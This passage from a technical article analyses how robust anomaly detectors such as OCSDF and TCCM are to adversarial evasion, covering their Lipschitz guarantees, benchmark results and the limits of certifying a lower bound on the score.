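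These attacks are small. A total length of 72/255 is about 0.28, while the budget of 4/255 per colour value used to test other detectors on CIFAR-10 allows up to 0.87. When Béthune and colleagues ran PGD with limits on total length, OCSDF held up much better than Deep SVDD, especially on CIFAR-10. But OCSDF starts at only 57.4%, so it has little accuracy to lose. With cats as normal and dogs as anomalies, its AUROC barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how different two pictures are.

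OCSDF's results on tabular data were also uneven. It ranked about seventh of 15 methods on average. On the web traffic in KDDCUP99, where three numbers describe each record, its AUROC averaged 67.5%, with a spread of 37 points between runs. Isolation forest, an older method that splits the data at random, reached 99.96%.

### A limit for one-step flow matching

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, propose TCCM, a detector for tabular data that keeps the full input dimension. It borrows from flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction in which each point should move to turn one distribution into another. Here the target is always the origin, so the network f(x, t) learns to output −x for normal records at every time t between 0 and 1. The score is the error at one fixed time:

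$$s(x)=\lVert f(x,t)+x\rVert$$

If f stretches no distance by more than a factor L, the triangle inequality shows that s is Lipschitz with K = L + 1. With L = 10 and a threshold of 2, for example, an anomaly that scores 13 stays detected for any change shorter than (13 − 2)/11 = 1. The proposition assumes a value for L. Li and colleagues note that every ReLU network has such a value and that spectral normalization or similar methods can keep it low. For an unconstrained network, however, L may be so large that the guarantee covers only negligible changes.

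On unaltered data, TCCM had the best average rank of 45 detectors on 47 datasets, both on AUROC and on a measure better suited to rare anomalies. In two-dimensional illustrations, it separated a ring of normal points from anomalies in the middle, and one crescent from another. Li and colleagues support their robustness claim with the proof rather than with attacks in these experiments.

The score has the same form as a reconstruction error, with −f(x, t) as the copy, and it can fail in the same way. A network that outputs −x for every input meets the training objective perfectly and gives every anomaly a score of zero. Its L is 1, so the proposition's guarantee of K = 2 is correct but useless. Li and colleagues prove that anomalies score higher on average in an idealised Gaussian setting, but they assume that the network's output does not match −x for anomalies. Their experiments suggest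 that trained networks usually meet this assumption on ordinary benchmarks.

### Distant anomalies that already look normal

A Lipschitz guarantee protects an anomaly only if the anomaly scores above the threshold before the attacker modifies it. In the login example, the encoder f(x, y) = x with the score |x − 1| has a Lipschitz constant of K = 1, which is as good as OCSDF's. With a threshold of 2, this guarantees that a flood at (4, 0), which scores 3, stays detected unless the attacker moves it by at least 1. But the password guesser at (1, 50) scores 0 and passes undetected without any change.

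Ruling this out requires a limit in the other direction, so that inputs far from normal data cannot have embeddings near normal ones. Suppose that the score of every input is at least λ times its distance from the nearest normal record, and that every harmful input is at least R away from all of them. After a change of size e, a harmful input is still at least R − e away, so the detector catches it whenever

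$$\lambda(R-e)>T$$

With λ = 0.5, R = 10, e = 2 and T = 3, the score cannot fall below 4. This guarantee against evasion doesn't depend on K, though a large K would make false alarms easy to provoke.

The bi-Lipschitz condition would supply such a λ but is stricter than necessary, since it also keeps anomalies apart from each other. For example, the encoder |x| + |y| has λ = 1 when (0, 0) is the only normal record, even though it maps two numbers to one. A true signed distance would also have λ = 1 outside the normal region, so a perfectly trained OCSDF would close the gap. But its certificate proves only that the score changes slowly, not that it keeps rising with distance. Multiplying the upper limits of the individual layers gives an upper limit for K. Multiplying their lower constants cannot prove a positive λ for a network that narrows, because any layer with fewer outputs than inputs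 has a lower constant of zero. The method therefore fails even for the |x| + |y| encoder, where λ is 1.
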